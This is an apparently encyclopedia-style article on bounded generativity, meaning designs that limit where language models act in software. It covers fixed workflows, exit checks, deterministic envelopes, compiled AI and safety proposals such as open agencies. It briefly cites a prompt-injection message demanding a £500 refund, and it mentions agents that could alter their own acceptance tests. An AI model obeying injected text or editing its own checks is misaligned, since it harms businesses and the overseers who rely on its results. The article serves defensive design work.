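# Bounded generativity: restricting where generative components may act in an AI system

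## What bounded generativity means and where the idea comes from

Bounded generativity is a way of building software around a language model, an AI system that generates text. The designer lets the model act freely only at certain stages and leaves everything else to ordinary code or fixed rules. For example, a shop might have a model read customers' messages while a conventional program decides who gets a refund. The aim is to make the system more predictable, because a language model may give different results for the same input in the same state, while ordinary code gives the same result each time.

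"Bounded generativity" is not an established term. Engineers describe much the same idea as fixed workflows, structured automation, deterministic envelopes, schema gating, propose-verify-commit designs or compiled AI. In AI safety, it appears in proposals for "open agencies" and "cognitive emulation". These terms overlap but are not synonyms, mostly because each refers to a restriction in a different place.

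### What a bound restricts

In a bounded system, code enforces at which stages a language model may act, what it may output there and what effect the output has. A line in the model's instructions such as "never refund more than the purchase price" is not a bound, because the model can still produce a larger figure. *Grounded Inference* (O'Neill, 2026) describes a prompt as context that shifts the probabilities of the next token (a word or part of a word), which is much weaker than a command.

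A generative component is a part of the system whose output comes from a language model and may differ between runs on the same input. A deterministic component is ordinary code or a fixed rule. Deterministic components can also produce prose, so a reader can't tell the two kinds apart by how their output looks. O'Neill gives the example of a script that fills in a letter template from database records.

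Designers can restrict four things, more or less independently. One is control flow, the order in which a system's steps run and whatever decides which step comes next. In a fixed workflow, developers write that order in advance and the program calls a model only at named steps. In an agent loop, the model chooses each step and tool, and when to stop. *Workflow vs. Agent*, a post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, distinguishes the two by who controls the next action at run time, and warns against judging by appearances. Several models that play different roles, retry and vote still form a workflow if the developers can list all the branches and stopping conditions beforehand. A system that draws up a flowchart and then rewrites it halfway through is closer to an agent.

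Designers separately choose what the model may output at a given step. It might be free to write anything, or it might have to return one of five labels or a record with named fields. One way to guarantee the form is constrained decoding, where the software blocks, at each token, every continuation that would break a given grammar or schema. Another is to let the model write freely and then apply an exit check, a test that the output must pass before the rest of the system relies on it.

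A designer can limit a model's authority by treating its output, even when well-formed, as a proposal that code or a person then accepts or discards. Until it is accepted, the output does not change authoritative state. Authoritative state means the records and actions that later steps and the outside world treat as settled, such as a sent payment or a row in the accounts.

The remaining choice is when the model generates. It can do so while the system is in use, or developers can use it beforehand to help write a program, which they then test and run without the model. One name for the second approach is compiled AI, and an article from the technical publisher O'Reilly gives the slogan "Generate once, run reliably forever". In a halfway arrangement, the model writes a new plan for each task and the system follows it exactly.

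A designer can restrict one of these without restricting the others. An agent loop whose tool calls must all match a schema has a narrow output space, but the model still chooses which steps to take and when. In a fixed workflow that emails the model's text straight to customers, code sets the order of steps, but the model can write anything and nothing checks the text before it is sent. A claim that a system is "deterministic" or "constrained" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which of the four the designer restricted.

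### A refund request built three ways

Suppose a customer writes to an online shop: "The kettle from my last order arrived cracked and I'd like my money back." The shop refunds damaged goods within 30 days of delivery, up to the price paid and once per item.

If the system is built as an agent loop, the model receives the message, the refund policy, and tools that look up orders, issue refunds and send email. The model decides what to look up, whether the customer qualifies, how much to refund and what to write. In this version, the refund tool pays whatever amount the model enters.

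In the fixed workflow, code first fetches the logged-in customer's orders. The model reads the customer's message and records the item, the type of request and the reason, choosing the last two from lists. Code then confirms that the customer bought the item, applies the 30-day limit, looks for an earlier refund, and pays or declines. The model drafts a reply explaining the outcome. If the draft mentions any sum other than the one in the payment record, it fails the exit check and a standard letter goes out instead. Requests that the model labels "other" go to a staff member.

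The rule-based form has no model. The customer picks the order, the item and the reason from menus. The same code then applies the same rules, and the customer receives the standard letter.

| Possible mistake | Agent loop | Fixed workflow | Form without a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreading what the customer wants | Yes | Yes | No, though the customer may pick the wrong menu entry |
| Paying too much, too late or twice | Yes | No, if the code is correct | No, if the code is correct |
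| Refunding the wrong item | Yes | Yes, if that item also qualifies | Only if the customer selects it |
| Skipping the order look-up | Yes | No | No |
| A false statement in the reply | Yes | Yes, wherever the exit check does not look | Only if the standard letter is wrong |
| Repeating a badly written rule in every case | Sometimes; the model may depart from it | Yes | Yes |
| Having no answer to an unforeseen request | Less often; the model can improvise, well or badly | Yes; staff take over | Yes |

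The workflow prevents the errors that most directly cost the shop money, whatever the model outputs. A message containing the words "ignore the policy and refund £500" can at worst distort the record and the draft. But the model can still misread a message, and some misreadings pass every check. If the customer bought a kettle and a toaster last week and the model enters the toaster by mistake, the code will find a recent purchase with no earlier refund and pay out the wrong sum while following its rules. The check on the reply catches a wrong amount but would miss a sentence promising a replacement kettle that nobody has ordered.

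The last row of the table shows the drawback of a fixed workflow. Coverage is the share of real inputs that the workflow was designed to handle, and this one has no branch for a customer who would rather keep the cracked kettle and get half the money back. The agent loop might handle that request sensibly, or it might invent a discount policy.

Intermediate designs are easy to build. If the shop rewrites the refund tool to refuse any payment outside the rules, the agent keeps its free control flow but loses its authority over the money, and the second row of its column changes from "yes" to "no". *Workflow vs. Agent* mentions another mixture, in which a script handles refunds in simple cases and an agent handles the rest of the conversation. The task alone does not determine whether to use a workflow or an agent. Anthropic's guide *Building effective agents* (December 2024) lists refund requests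 among the queries that a workflow can route to a specialised process, but its appendix calls customer support a natural fit for more open-ended agents, partly because ordinary code can handle actions such as issuing the refund.

### Why a model's output varies even at temperature zero

Switching off a language model's randomness is a common suggestion, but in practice identical input often still gives different output. At each step the model computes a score for every possible next token, and a setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the choice among them. At temperature zero the software always takes the token with the highest score, which should make the output repeatable.

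The main reason is the arithmetic. Computers store most fractions only approximately, so the order in which numbers are added can change the last digits of the sum. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. The processors that run language models split each calculation across thousands of parallel threads, and the order in which they combine the partial sums can change with the load on the machine and the other requests in the same batch. The difference is usually too small to matter, but when two candidate tokens have almost the same score, it can reverse their ranking. Because the model conditions each later token on the earlier ones, the outputs of two runs may then diverge completely.

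Hosted services add causes of their own. O'Neill notes that a provider can change the hidden instructions sent with a request, or patch the model without changing its name. He cites Atil and colleagues, who found that accuracy differed by up to 15 percent across identical runs of hosted models set up to be deterministic. He also cites Pape and colleagues, who saw benchmark scores move by up to 16.6 percentage points when they changed only the software that runs the model. This second result matters most to a team that tests a model on one installation and deploys it on another.

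O'Neill calls exact repeatability practically infeasible at scale without giving up the parallel computation that makes these models fast. Even exact repeatability would have limited value, because a perfectly repeatable model can repeat a wrong answer, and real inputs seldom recur word for word. Two customers with the same cracked kettle will describe it differently, and setting the temperature to zero does not ensure that the model files both complaints under the same heading.

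### The principle in *Grounded Inference*

O'Neill's paper, a single-author preprint of June 2026, contains perhaps the plainest statement of the design principle. A system should use a generative model only where the task needs something that no deterministic method can do, such as interpreting free text. Code should extract all structured data from the input as early as possible, so that the model sees only what is left, and the system should validate the model's output before anything else uses it. In the refund workflow, code fetches the order number and delivery date from the shop's records, so the model never has to copy them. Code should also handle data that looks unstructured if a simple pattern-matching rule can extract it reliably.

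O'Neill applies the principle by dividing a system into four parts. The "probabilistic engine" is the model, which keeps no memory between calls. The "state registry" is the database or document store that holds the facts. The "deterministic orchestrator" is the ordinary program that runs the business logic. The "model encapsulator" is the only part that communicates with the model. It sends a request and checks the answer against a fixed schema or other contract. If the answer fails, it clears the model's session and tries again with the error attached, up to a set limit, such as three attempts. After that it reports failure, and the orchestrator halts the automated process, logs the evidence and leaves the case for a person.

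The paper names two habits that this arrangement should prevent. One is using the model as a data worker, to process records that a conventional program could handle. O'Neill would instead have the model write the conversion program, which would be accepted only if it passed tests. This is the restriction in time described above. The other habit is using the conversation as the system's memory. After "x = 5" runs in a compiled language, x is guaranteed to stay 5 until something reassigns it. There is no such guarantee when the same characters appear in a long prompt, and if the model loses track of the value, it will supply a plausible one without raising an error.

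O'Neill lists model-based routing, where the model's judgement of an input determines which branch the program takes, among the failures of bad design. But Anthropic recommends it for inputs that fall into distinct categories, if a language model or an older kind of classifier can classify them accurately. The refund workflow uses it too, since the label "other" sends a message to staff. The code in that workflow fixes the set of branches and the model picks among them, so an error can only send a message down the wrong one of those branches. This still seems to count as bounded control flow, though a weaker form than O'Neill would like.

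The other difficulty is validation. O'Neill rejects the assumption that a model can reliably find and correct its own mistakes. In his worked example, a system that repairs broken data pipelines, the first check is deterministic: a sandbox tests whether the model's proposed code runs. The next check is whether the parsed data agree with the written documentation. For this, the encapsulator sends the question to the same model in a fresh session and accepts its pass or fail. The fresh session removes the influence of the earlier conversation, but it doesn't make the judgement deterministic. He probably had little choice, because code cannot test whether data agree with a prose document. The principle requires validation, but for many tasks the available exit check tests the form of an answer much better than its truth. O'Neill reports no experiments, so the paper is evidence of how engineers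 reason about the problem, not of how well the remedy works.

### Earlier versions of the idea

Dividing language work into stages is much older than language models. Peyrichou (2026), in *The Generation-Recognition Asymmetry*, summarises the classic text-generation pipeline of Reiter and Dale. Document planning selects the content, microplanning chooses the words, which facts to merge into one sentence and how to refer to things, and surface realisation produces the sentence. A program built this way settles the content before the wording, much as the refund workflow settles the payment before the model drafts the letter. Rule-based dialogue managers, the software behind many older telephone menus and customer-service chatbots, similarly controlled conversations with a table of states and allowed moves between them. *Workflow vs. Agent* cites earlier precedents, including the planners of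 early AI and the "scripts" that Schank and Abelson used in 1977 to explain how people get through stereotyped situations.

The builders of those systems had little choice about the structure, because they had no component that could turn a message into a sensible response in one step. Language models can do this, so a developer can now drop the intermediate stages and needs a reason to keep them.

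The now common terms for that decision come from Anthropic's guide of December 2024. It defines workflows as systems in which models and tools are "orchestrated through predefined code paths", and agents as systems in which models direct their own processes and tool use. Anthropic advises developers to look for the simplest solution, which may be a single model call, and to add complexity only when it demonstrably improves results. It recommends workflows for well-defined tasks, where they offer predictability and consistency, and agents for open-ended problems where nobody can foresee the number of steps, though agents cost more and their errors can compound. Anthropic bases this advice on its work with dozens of teams and gives no measurements.

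Anthropic's category of workflows also includes more than fixed workflows. One of its patterns, prompt chaining, runs a set sequence of model calls with programmed checks in between, and is fully bounded. In another, orchestrator-workers, a central model chooses how to split the task into subtasks and delegates them to other models. Code still sets the overall structure, but the model determines much of what happens within it.

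The O'Reilly article uses the distinction to make a sharper recommendation for businesses, which it calls structured automation. In its example, a customer writes "Hey, you messed up my order!" The model asks questions to find out what is wrong, and a predefined workflow then checks stock and shipping and determines whether to offer a refund, a reshipment or something else. In the opposite practice, called "prompt and pray", the developer puts the business rules in the prompt and trusts the model to follow them.

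### What AI safety researchers wanted from it

Separate work concerned with far more capable systems arrived at similar structures. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) criticizes the habit of picturing advanced AI as one rational agent with a goal of its own. Drexler proposed "comprehensive AI services" instead, in which general capability would come from a growing collection of services that perform tasks, including developing new services, and agents would be one product among many. He argued that restricting the resources and information that cross a component's boundary constrains what the component can do, even if its inner workings remain opaque. He also argued that a system can be kept to a bounded task without being kept ignorant. For example, a translation service may get better at translating as it learns more about the world, without taking on other tasks. Drexler held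 that such arrangements mitigate the problem of controlling advanced AI but do not solve it.

Drexler's later essay, *The Open Agency Model*, applies the idea to language models. He observes that these models produce many different outputs on request and that people discard most of them, and he would organise large undertakings in a similar way. Generative models propose plans, a varied set of critics helps people choose among them, and separate task-bound agents carry out the chosen steps under schedules and budgets, while independent monitors guide revisions. This mainly limits authority, since a plan has no effect until something other than the model that proposed it selects it. Drexler adds that the scheme divides roles, not competence, so an arbitrarily capable system could fill any or all of them. One reader doubted that such an agency could act fast enough to stop a hostile AI, and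 argued that components that are each mostly well-behaved could still push the whole in a bad direction, for instance by competing for larger budgets. The same reader asked what the scheme adds to an ordinary organisation that buys AI tools. The researcher known as davidad used a related name in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, and in March 2024 described that draft as largely superseded by his programme Safeguarded AI.

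*Cognitive Emulation* (2023) set out the research direction of Conjecture, an AI safety company that wanted "predictably boundable systems" as an easier goal than fully aligned AI and a step towards it. The paper uses "Magic" to mean any computation that works without anyone understanding how, which includes most of modern machine learning. It accepts that a useful system will need some Magic, but proposes using as little as possible, recording where and why each piece occurs, and building the rest from parts that people understand. The aim is a system that stays within roughly human abilities and fails in roughly human ways. This is more restrictive than a refund workflow because it would limit what the system is capable of as well as where it may act.

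The company shared few technical details, citing the race among other developers. It conceded that its approach would be slower and gave an example from chess, where Deep Blue needed a great deal of custom human work yet was far weaker than AlphaZero, which is in some sense the simpler system. It also relied on the claim that people have long experience of building safe systems at the human level of ability. A reader of *Cognitive Emulation* disputed this claim, pointing to corporations whose leaders race one another into danger.

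These authors hoped to reduce how much of a system has to be checked. Conjecture's model is the programming language Rust, which rules out certain memory errors by default and requires programmers to mark any code without that guarantee with the keyword "unsafe", so that reviewers know where to look. Drexler expected a similar benefit if components passed plans to each other as readable documents. A critic could then inspect a plan without having to interpret the network that wrote it, and could reject a plan that was badly explained. In the refund workflow, a reviewer would check the record that the model fills in and the letter that it drafts, whereas in the agent loop the reviewer would have to check every choice the model makes.

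## How the bounds are built

Published designs for bounded systems fall roughly into four groups: fixed workflows, propose-verify-commit designs, plan-first designs and compiled AI. Each lets the model act freely at a different point, which largely determines what can still go wrong.

### Fixed workflows and state machines

Programmers often build a fixed workflow as a state machine, a program that is always in one of a fixed list of states, such as "waiting for documents" or "approved". A table lists the permitted moves between states. At a designated step, code assembles a prompt, calls the model, checks the answer's format and stores the answer. Code then applies a rule to the stored values to select the next state.

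*Compiled AI* (Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example from health insurance, a program that reviews requests for GLP-1 drugs, which doctors prescribe for diabetes and weight loss. The model reads a written summary of the patient's chart and fills in four fields: whether the patient has been diagnosed with type 2 diabetes, the current A1C reading (a measure of average blood sugar), the body mass index, and whether the treatments the insurer wants tried first have failed. The program allows three attempts at this step. If the A1C reading is not between 3 and 20, the case goes to a human reviewer. Otherwise the code approves every patient with a diabetes diagnosis, approves patients with a body mass index of 30 or more if the earlier treatments failed, and denies the rest. It logs each decision with the version of the rules that produced it.

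The example also shows how a check can miss the value that matters. The A1C reading doesn't affect the decision. A diabetes diagnosis is enough for approval by itself, but the printed program never tests that yes-or-no field. If the model mistakes "family history of type 2 diabetes" for a diagnosis, the code will approve the drug and log a decision that followed the rules. Trooskens and colleagues acknowledge that checks on the form of an answer miss such errors.

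When the model's answer is malformed, the code can retry, use a default or pass the case to a person. Developers also know roughly how much model use to expect. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) notes that some authors call a system "autonomous" only if a model determines the number of model calls, which is fixed in a workflow.

Commercial tools now support this approach. Salesforce, which sells customer service software, offers a language called Agent Script in which some instructions run as code without a model and others are prompts that a model interprets at run time. Anyone reading the script can see which instructions use the model. The company's engineers describe three underlying parts: an orchestration layer that moves the workflow from one step to the next, a stored record of each case's progress, and a separate part that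 handles actions on the outside world. The stored record lets Salesforce pause a case and resume it later. This account is the vendor's own and does not compare the product with other designs.

Conversation is harder to fit into fixed steps, because people answer questions out of order, change their minds and raise two things at once. A traditional state machine would need a branch for each of these turns. Model-to-command dialogue systems instead give the model the user's message, the conversation so far and a list of available procedures. The model translates the message into commands from a short fixed vocabulary, such as "start this procedure", "fill in this field", "cancel" or "fetch a person". Business logic written by developers then executes the commands.

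Suppose a bank's program has asked a customer how much she wants to transfer, and she replies, "Two hundred, but what's my balance first?" The model returns one command to set the amount to 200 and another to start the balance enquiry. The code shows her the balance, then returns to the transfer and asks for the next missing field. The transfer limit and the identity check are in the code, so the model cannot bypass them. If the model returns a command outside the vocabulary, the code discards it and asks the customer to rephrase. A valid but mistaken command is harder to catch. An amount of 2,000 instead of 200 would pass unless it broke a limit, so the program should read the details back to her before it sends the money.

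*From Research Question to Scientific Workflow* (2026) proposes a similar division for scientific computing. A researcher might ask to compare mutation patterns in European and African populations across five chromosomes. The model extracts the intent from that sentence, and a deterministic layer turns the intent into a runnable workflow. Otherwise, someone would have to find the right data files and prepare the configuration by hand. The architecture guarantees that identical intents produce identical workflows, but if the model extracts different intents from the same sentence on two runs, the workflows will still differ.

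### Propose, verify, commit

A fixed workflow is only possible if developers can list the steps in advance. They usually can't for a coding agent, because the files it needs to change depend on what it finds when it reads the code. Propose-verify-commit designs let the model choose its own steps, but they restrict what happens to the result.

Srinivasan (2026), in *A Methodology for Selecting and Composing Runtime Architecture Patterns*, uses the term "stochastic-deterministic boundary" for the arrangement by which a model's output becomes a system action. It has four parts: a proposer, a verifier, a commit step and a reject signal. Srinivasan provides a reference implementation for an agent that handles contract renewals over 90 days. Such an agent might propose renewing a supplier's contract for a year at £12,000. The verifier could then check whether the contract is due and whether the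 budget covers it. If so, the commit step would place the order and record it. If not, the reject signal would return the reason, and the contract would stay unchanged.

The boundary also needs limits on time and effort. According to *Production Agent Architecture Methodology*, the DAIR.AI Academy site's summary of the paper, Srinivasan specifies a deadline, a retry budget and a policy on partial results for each of six common patterns. The paper's main complaint, according to the summary, is that teams accidentally leave these choices to their software framework's defaults.

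Srinivasan also identifies a failure called replay divergence. Conventional systems often recover from a crash by replaying a log of past events, which works because the same events lead to the same state. If a language model processes the log, and someone has since changed the model version or the prompt, the replay can produce a different state. One remedy is to log the accepted output as well as the request, so that recovery doesn't require calling the model again.

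The reject signal is easy to neglect. Afoud and Wu (2026), in *VReAct*, point out that a stuck agent will continue until it exhausts its budget, instead of reporting failure, if nothing outside its loop can reject its output. In their design, a deterministic controller enforces the verdict of every check, so an agent that can't meet the requirements stops by declining the task. In their small pilot, deterministic checks produced eight of the nine corrections at no marginal cost, and adding a planning stage made performance worse once those checks were present. With so few corrections, the pilot mainly shows how such a system stops, and Afoud and Wu claim little more for it.

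### Schema-gated orchestration

A schema is a machine-readable description of the fields and values that a request may contain. *Talk Freely, Execute Strictly* (Strickland, Vijeta and colleagues, 2026) uses schemas as the verifier in a design for scientific computing, where researchers want to make requests in plain language but need repeatable calculations. The design separates conversational authority (interpreting requests, proposing actions and asking questions) from execution authority (running actions). The paper calls a system "schema-described" if it uses schemas to tell the model about its tools but still permits other actions. In a schema-gated system, an action can run only if it validates against a schema.

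In the worked example, a researcher wants to design a low-chromium superalloy. The model searches a registry of approved workflows and the researcher picks one. The system then loads the list of parameters for that workflow, and the researcher supplies them in conversation. Code checks their types, permitted ranges and consistency before it starts the calculation. If a value is missing or out of range, the model asks about it. Later, the researcher wants to try a different method of cross-validation (testing a statistical model on data held back from it). The system changes that one parameter, repeats the checks and runs the workflow again, so the researcher can compare the two results directly.

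Strickland and colleagues argue that checking each tool call separately is not enough. For example, a pipeline might load a dataset, train a predictive model on certain columns and then use that model to search for new materials. Each call can be well-formed even if the dataset lacks those columns. They therefore propose checking the whole workflow before any of it runs, to confirm that the steps contain no loops, each output has the type the next step needs, every parameter has a value and every tool is available. They call this check schema-gated orchestration.

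Strickland and colleagues also reviewed 20 existing systems and found only two that scored at least 3.5 out of 5 for both determinism and conversational flexibility: OpenAI's tool-calling interface and Microsoft's Copilot Studio. Language models from three families assigned the scores over 15 sessions. The scores were mostly consistent across models, but the models could all be wrong in the same way. The two systems apply their gate to single tool calls, while the architecture that Strickland and colleagues propose checks the whole chain. They present it as a proposal that has not yet been tested.

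The likely weakness is coverage, because a scientist who needs an analysis outside the registry can discuss it with the model but can't run it until someone adds it. *ChatSpatial*, a system for analysing gene activity across tissue, makes a similar tradeoff. Its model selects from ready-made tool schemas instead of writing code as other agents do, because generated code may call functions that don't exist or use the wrong parameters.

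### The deterministic envelope

A schema can show that an output has the right form, but it does not settle when two different outputs amount to the same result. Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, address this in a conceptual paper published in October. Work starts from an accepted state, s⁻, such as a version of a program together with its requirements and quality rules. The model then works in a "variation space", B, where it may call tools, try things and follow a different path on each run. This produces a result, y. An exit check, G, accepts or rejects y, and only an accepted result becomes the new authoritative state, s⁺:

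s⁻ → B → G → s⁺

Mandl and colleagues call this controlled passage from one authoritative state to the next a deterministic envelope. The processing inside may vary but the rule for accepting its result may not. Before the run starts, developers define a projection, π, which is a function that keeps the properties of a result that later steps rely on and drops everything else. Two results are process-equivalent when their projections are equal:

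y ≡ y′ if and only if π(y) = π(y′)

Developers also fix a set of exit conditions, C. The acceptance rule is:

G(s⁻, π(y)) = accept if and only if π(y) satisfies C

The paper's example is a coding agent that has to add a check on IBANs, the international bank account numbers, to a payment service. An IBAN contains a built-in test against typing errors. When a program moves its first four characters to the end and replaces each letter with a number, the resulting long number must leave a remainder of 1 on division by 97. Two runs of the agent might write that test as follows:

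```python
# Patch A
def valid_iban(s):
    moved = s[4:] + s[:4]
    digits = "".join(str(int(c, 36)) for c in moved)
    return int(digits) % 97 == 1

# Patch B
def valid_iban(text):
    remainder = 0
    for c in text[4:] + text[:4]:
        n = int(c) if c.isdigit() else ord(c) - 55
        remainder = (remainder * (10 if n < 10 else 100) + n) % 97
    return remainder == 1
```

Patch A builds the whole number and divides once, while patch B goes through the characters and keeps a running remainder. In the paper's example, the projection records test results, the behaviour of the public interface, new dependencies, security findings and the files the patch touches. It leaves out names, comments and code structure. Suppose both patches pass the tests, leave the interface unchanged, add no dependencies, raise no security findings and change only the payments folder. Then π(A) = π(B), and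 the two patches count as the same result even though they share almost no code.

There are seven exit conditions. For example, the service must reject an invalid IBAN with a particular error code, all existing tests must still pass, and any new dependency must come from an approved list. A run that imports an unlisted IBAN library fails, even if the library works. The agent has no write access to the acceptance tests or the approved list, so that it can't change the standard for its own work. One condition also confirms that the tests are unchanged.

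The envelope ensures that every accepted result has met the conditions, but accepted results need not be equivalent. A patch that uses a library from the approved list would also satisfy the conditions, but its projection would show a new dependency. Repeating the task can therefore produce a different accepted program. For more consistency, Mandl and colleagues suggest allowing less variation, moving more of the work into fixed rules, comparing several runs or adding human review.

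The projection can also miss an important difference. Patch A accepts gb82west12345698765432, a valid IBAN typed in lower case, but patch B rejects it. If neither the requirement nor the tests mention lower case, the two patches count as equivalent, and the company may learn of the difference from a customer. Mandl and colleagues describe this gap and would respond by refining the requirement and adding a test. A projection that is too coarse hides such differences, while one that is too fine treats every renamed variable as a new result. Mandl and colleagues give no general method for finding the right level of detail, and they have run no experiments.

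For longer jobs, developers can chain envelopes so that each one starts from the previous one's accepted state. A later failure then does not require repeating the earlier work. Each run also records the starting state, the path taken, the check results and the accepted state. An auditor can use this record, instead of reproducing the model's output, to see why a patch was accepted.

### Plan first, then execute

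An agent loop consults the model after every tool result. Enabe (2026), in *Profile-Then-Reason*, argues that this is wasteful when the steps are largely foreseeable, and has the model choose them all at the start. The inputs are a task, a description of the data, a catalogue of tools and any constraints. A run then has up to six stages:

1. The model writes a profile. This contains a finite list of tool calls with their parameters, along with the model's confidence, its assumptions and rules for small adjustments during the run. Code rejects a plan that names a tool outside the catalogue. If the plan is unreadable, the model gets one more try before the run aborts.
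2. Code computes a risk score between 0 and 1, a weighted average of five components, and compares it with two thresholds. Low-risk plans run exactly as written. For riskier ones, code may apply the adjustment rules.
3. Code works through the list. Where the plan marks a parameter "auto", a fixed rule fills it in from earlier results. If a tool fails, code may retry with altered parameters a set number of times.
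4. Code computes a trust score, which starts at 1 and falls with each failed call, empty result or other sign of trouble.
5. If trust is too low or a step has failed outright, the model may patch the plan once. Code then runs and checks the patched plan.
6. The model writes the answer from the recorded results and passes on any warnings from the check.

Enabe proves that a run has finite depth. With at most one repair, the model runs two or three times per task. If the original plan has L steps, the repaired plan has L♯ steps and each step allows N retries, the number of tool calls is at most (L + L♯)(1 + N). For example, a five-step plan with a four-step repair and two retries per step makes at most 27 tool calls. The limit of three model calls seems to be one too low, since it leaves out the extra try for an unreadable plan. Still, developers can know the limit in advance, whereas an agent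 loop has a limit only if they stop it after a set number of steps.

Enabe also proves that once the task and the plan are fixed, routing, execution and checking are deterministic, provided that the tools and rules are too. The repair and the final answer are still model calls, so two runs with the same plan may produce different answers. The plan itself may also differ between runs on the same task, and a tool such as a web search may return different pages on different days. The trust score is repeatable, but it measures only whether the steps went smoothly, so it doesn't fall if a search returns a long biography of the wrong John Smith.

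The main weakness is that the plan cannot change during a run, even when the right next step depends on what the system finds. For example, to answer which university the director of *Inception* attended, a system must first find out who directed it. An "auto" parameter may be able to carry the name from one search to the next, but the system cannot switch to a different approach if the first search shows that the question needs one.

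Enabe compared the design with ReAct, a standard agent loop, using four models on six sets of 50 questions. The design had a higher share of exactly correct answers in 16 of the 24 comparisons. It did best on factual look-ups and worse on algebra problems and on HotPotQA, whose questions need several linked searches. Enabe ran each comparison only once and warns that differences below about 0.10 in that share may be due to chance.

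### Compiled AI

Trooskens and colleagues have the model do its main work before deployment. They define compiled AI by three properties: the model generates code when developers build the workflow, not for each transaction; it takes no part in deciding what runs next; and every program must pass a series of checks before deployment.

The system takes a structured file describing the workflow. It selects tested templates and modules for routine matters such as database access and retries, and asks the model only for the business logic, usually a function of 20 to 50 lines. Automated checks then look for security flaws, examine the syntax and types, run the program in a sandbox on sample inputs and compare its output with known correct answers. If the program fails a check, the model receives the error message and rewrites the code. In the published pseudocode, the rewritten version then moves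 to the next check without repeating the earlier ones, so a rewrite that corrects a wrong answer could add a security flaw that goes undetected. A careful developer would restart the checks after each rewrite.

In its pure form, the deployed program uses no model. But many tasks involve free text, so the definition allows the program to call a model for a narrow job if developers have fixed the prompt, the output format and the conditions for the call beforehand. The insurance workflow described earlier is an example. It runs like any other fixed workflow, although a model wrote its code.

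Trooskens and colleagues report that the pure form completed 96 percent of 400 function-calling tasks, which require choosing the right function and its parameters. They also report that it recovered the cost of generating the code after about 17 transactions. On 5,680 invoices, code that didn't call a model got 20.3 percent of the key fields right. A version that called the model to read each field got 80.0 percent right, the same as using the model directly. Five of the nine authors work at XY.AI Labs, a vendor.

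All 16 failures on the function-calling tasks occurred before deployment, but the benchmark supplied the correct answers for the accuracy check. In real use, developers have correct answers only for their test cases. If those omit a type of request, or the workflow description contains a mistake, the program will apply the same wrong rule every time until someone notices. Reading the code before deployment should help, but the generated programs were harder to read than they could have been. They averaged 23.8 on a standard count of the separate paths through a program, compared with 8 for code written by people.

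Mandl and colleagues treat compiled AI as the limiting case of their envelope, in which variation ends before the program runs. A system can also combine these designs. For example, a step in a fixed workflow could contain an agent whose result has to pass a gate.

| Design | Freedom left to the model | Point of checking | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed workflow | What it writes at named steps | After each model call | A well-formed misreading passes, or an unusual request has no branch |
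| Propose, verify, commit | Which steps to take and what result to propose | Before the result becomes authoritative | The check leaves out a property that matters |
| Plan first, then execute | The plan, one repair and the final answer | On the plan's form before the run, and on the record of the run afterwards | Something found midway makes the plan unsuitable |
| Compiled AI | The code it writes beforehand, and sometimes reading text during use | Before deployment | A mistake in the description or the test cases recurs in every run |

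### Where to place a boundary

A sensible rule is to wait until a result is complete enough to check, then check it before it has any effect that nobody can undo. Most of the reasoning behind this rule comes from Mandl and colleagues, who place a boundary according to how a difference between runs could affect the rest of the process, regardless of where the model calls occur. For example, an agent that edits a private copy of a program can make 50 model calls without a check, because deleting the copy undoes all the edits. But if the agent can email customers, a check has to come before it sends the first message.

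Checking too early can block good work. If an agent renames a function, every file that uses the old name stops working until the agent has updated it, so a test run halfway through would reject a sound change. Frequent checks also add work, and many of them examine differences that would never have mattered.

If a check comes too late, other parts of the process can build on a result that the system later rejects. Databases avoid this with transactions, which keep a set of changes separate until the system accepts or cancels them all together. Outside services rarely offer anything similar, so some processes define compensating steps in advance, such as cancelling a hotel booking if the flight booking fails. If no such step exists, the check must come before the action.

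The two halves of the rule can conflict, because some irreversible actions depend on results that are hard to check. Mandl and colleagues recommend human approval for these actions, or no model at run time. If the result is easy to check, they would apply a strict check immediately before the irreversible action. The system can accept reversible results automatically if they are easy to check, and people can review a sample afterwards if they are not. Mandl and colleagues advise giving a model work that is much easier to check than to produce. Where checking is as hard as doing the work, the exit check amounts to human judgement and the model is effectively an assistant.

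Mandl and colleagues compared vendors' documentation and found that coding products already restrict their generative components at different points. GitHub's Copilot cloud agent makes its changes on a separate branch of the code, with limited network access. It cannot merge those changes into the main version, so the final review is an important check. Anthropic's Claude Code intercepts individual actions, which a person, a rule or another model may approve, depending on the settings. If a model approves them, the check itself may vary from run to run, and Mandl and colleagues leave open when such a check is reliable.

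## What would count as evidence

Advocates of bounded systems claim that the bounds make a system more predictable without an unacceptable loss of capability. To test this, researchers need to measure predictability and capability in two systems that differ mainly in their bounds. They also need to decide beforehand how much loss of capability is acceptable.

### Four senses of "predictable"

The strictest sense is repeatable output, where the same input always produces the same text. The refund form without a model meets this standard, but the refund workflow doesn't, because the model may word its letter differently each time. A shop often doesn't need repeatable output, since two letters can announce the same refund equally well in different words.

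For most purposes, it is enough that the same input leads to the same result, but someone has to define which differences matter. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) did this in *τ-bench*, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline. A language model plays the customer, so the conversation changes from run to run. The agent succeeds if the final database matches the single correct end state and its messages contain the required facts, such as the amount of a refund. Like the projection in a deterministic envelope, this test can miss important differences. For example, an agent that processes a return without asking the customer to confirm it breaks the policy but still passes.

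A system can also be predictable in the sense that someone can list in advance everything it could do to the outside world. The refund workflow can only pay a permitted refund, send a letter or pass the case to staff. The best evidence for such a list comes from reading the code, because tests can reveal a forbidden effect but can't rule one out. If 300 runs produce no forbidden payment, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the true rate is still about 1 percent, or 100 forbidden payments in every 10,000 requests. The list also has to include the conditions under which each action is permitted. *Stateful CARS* (Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan, 2026) gives the example of a refund that the rules permit only after the system has authenticated the customer and checked who owns the order.

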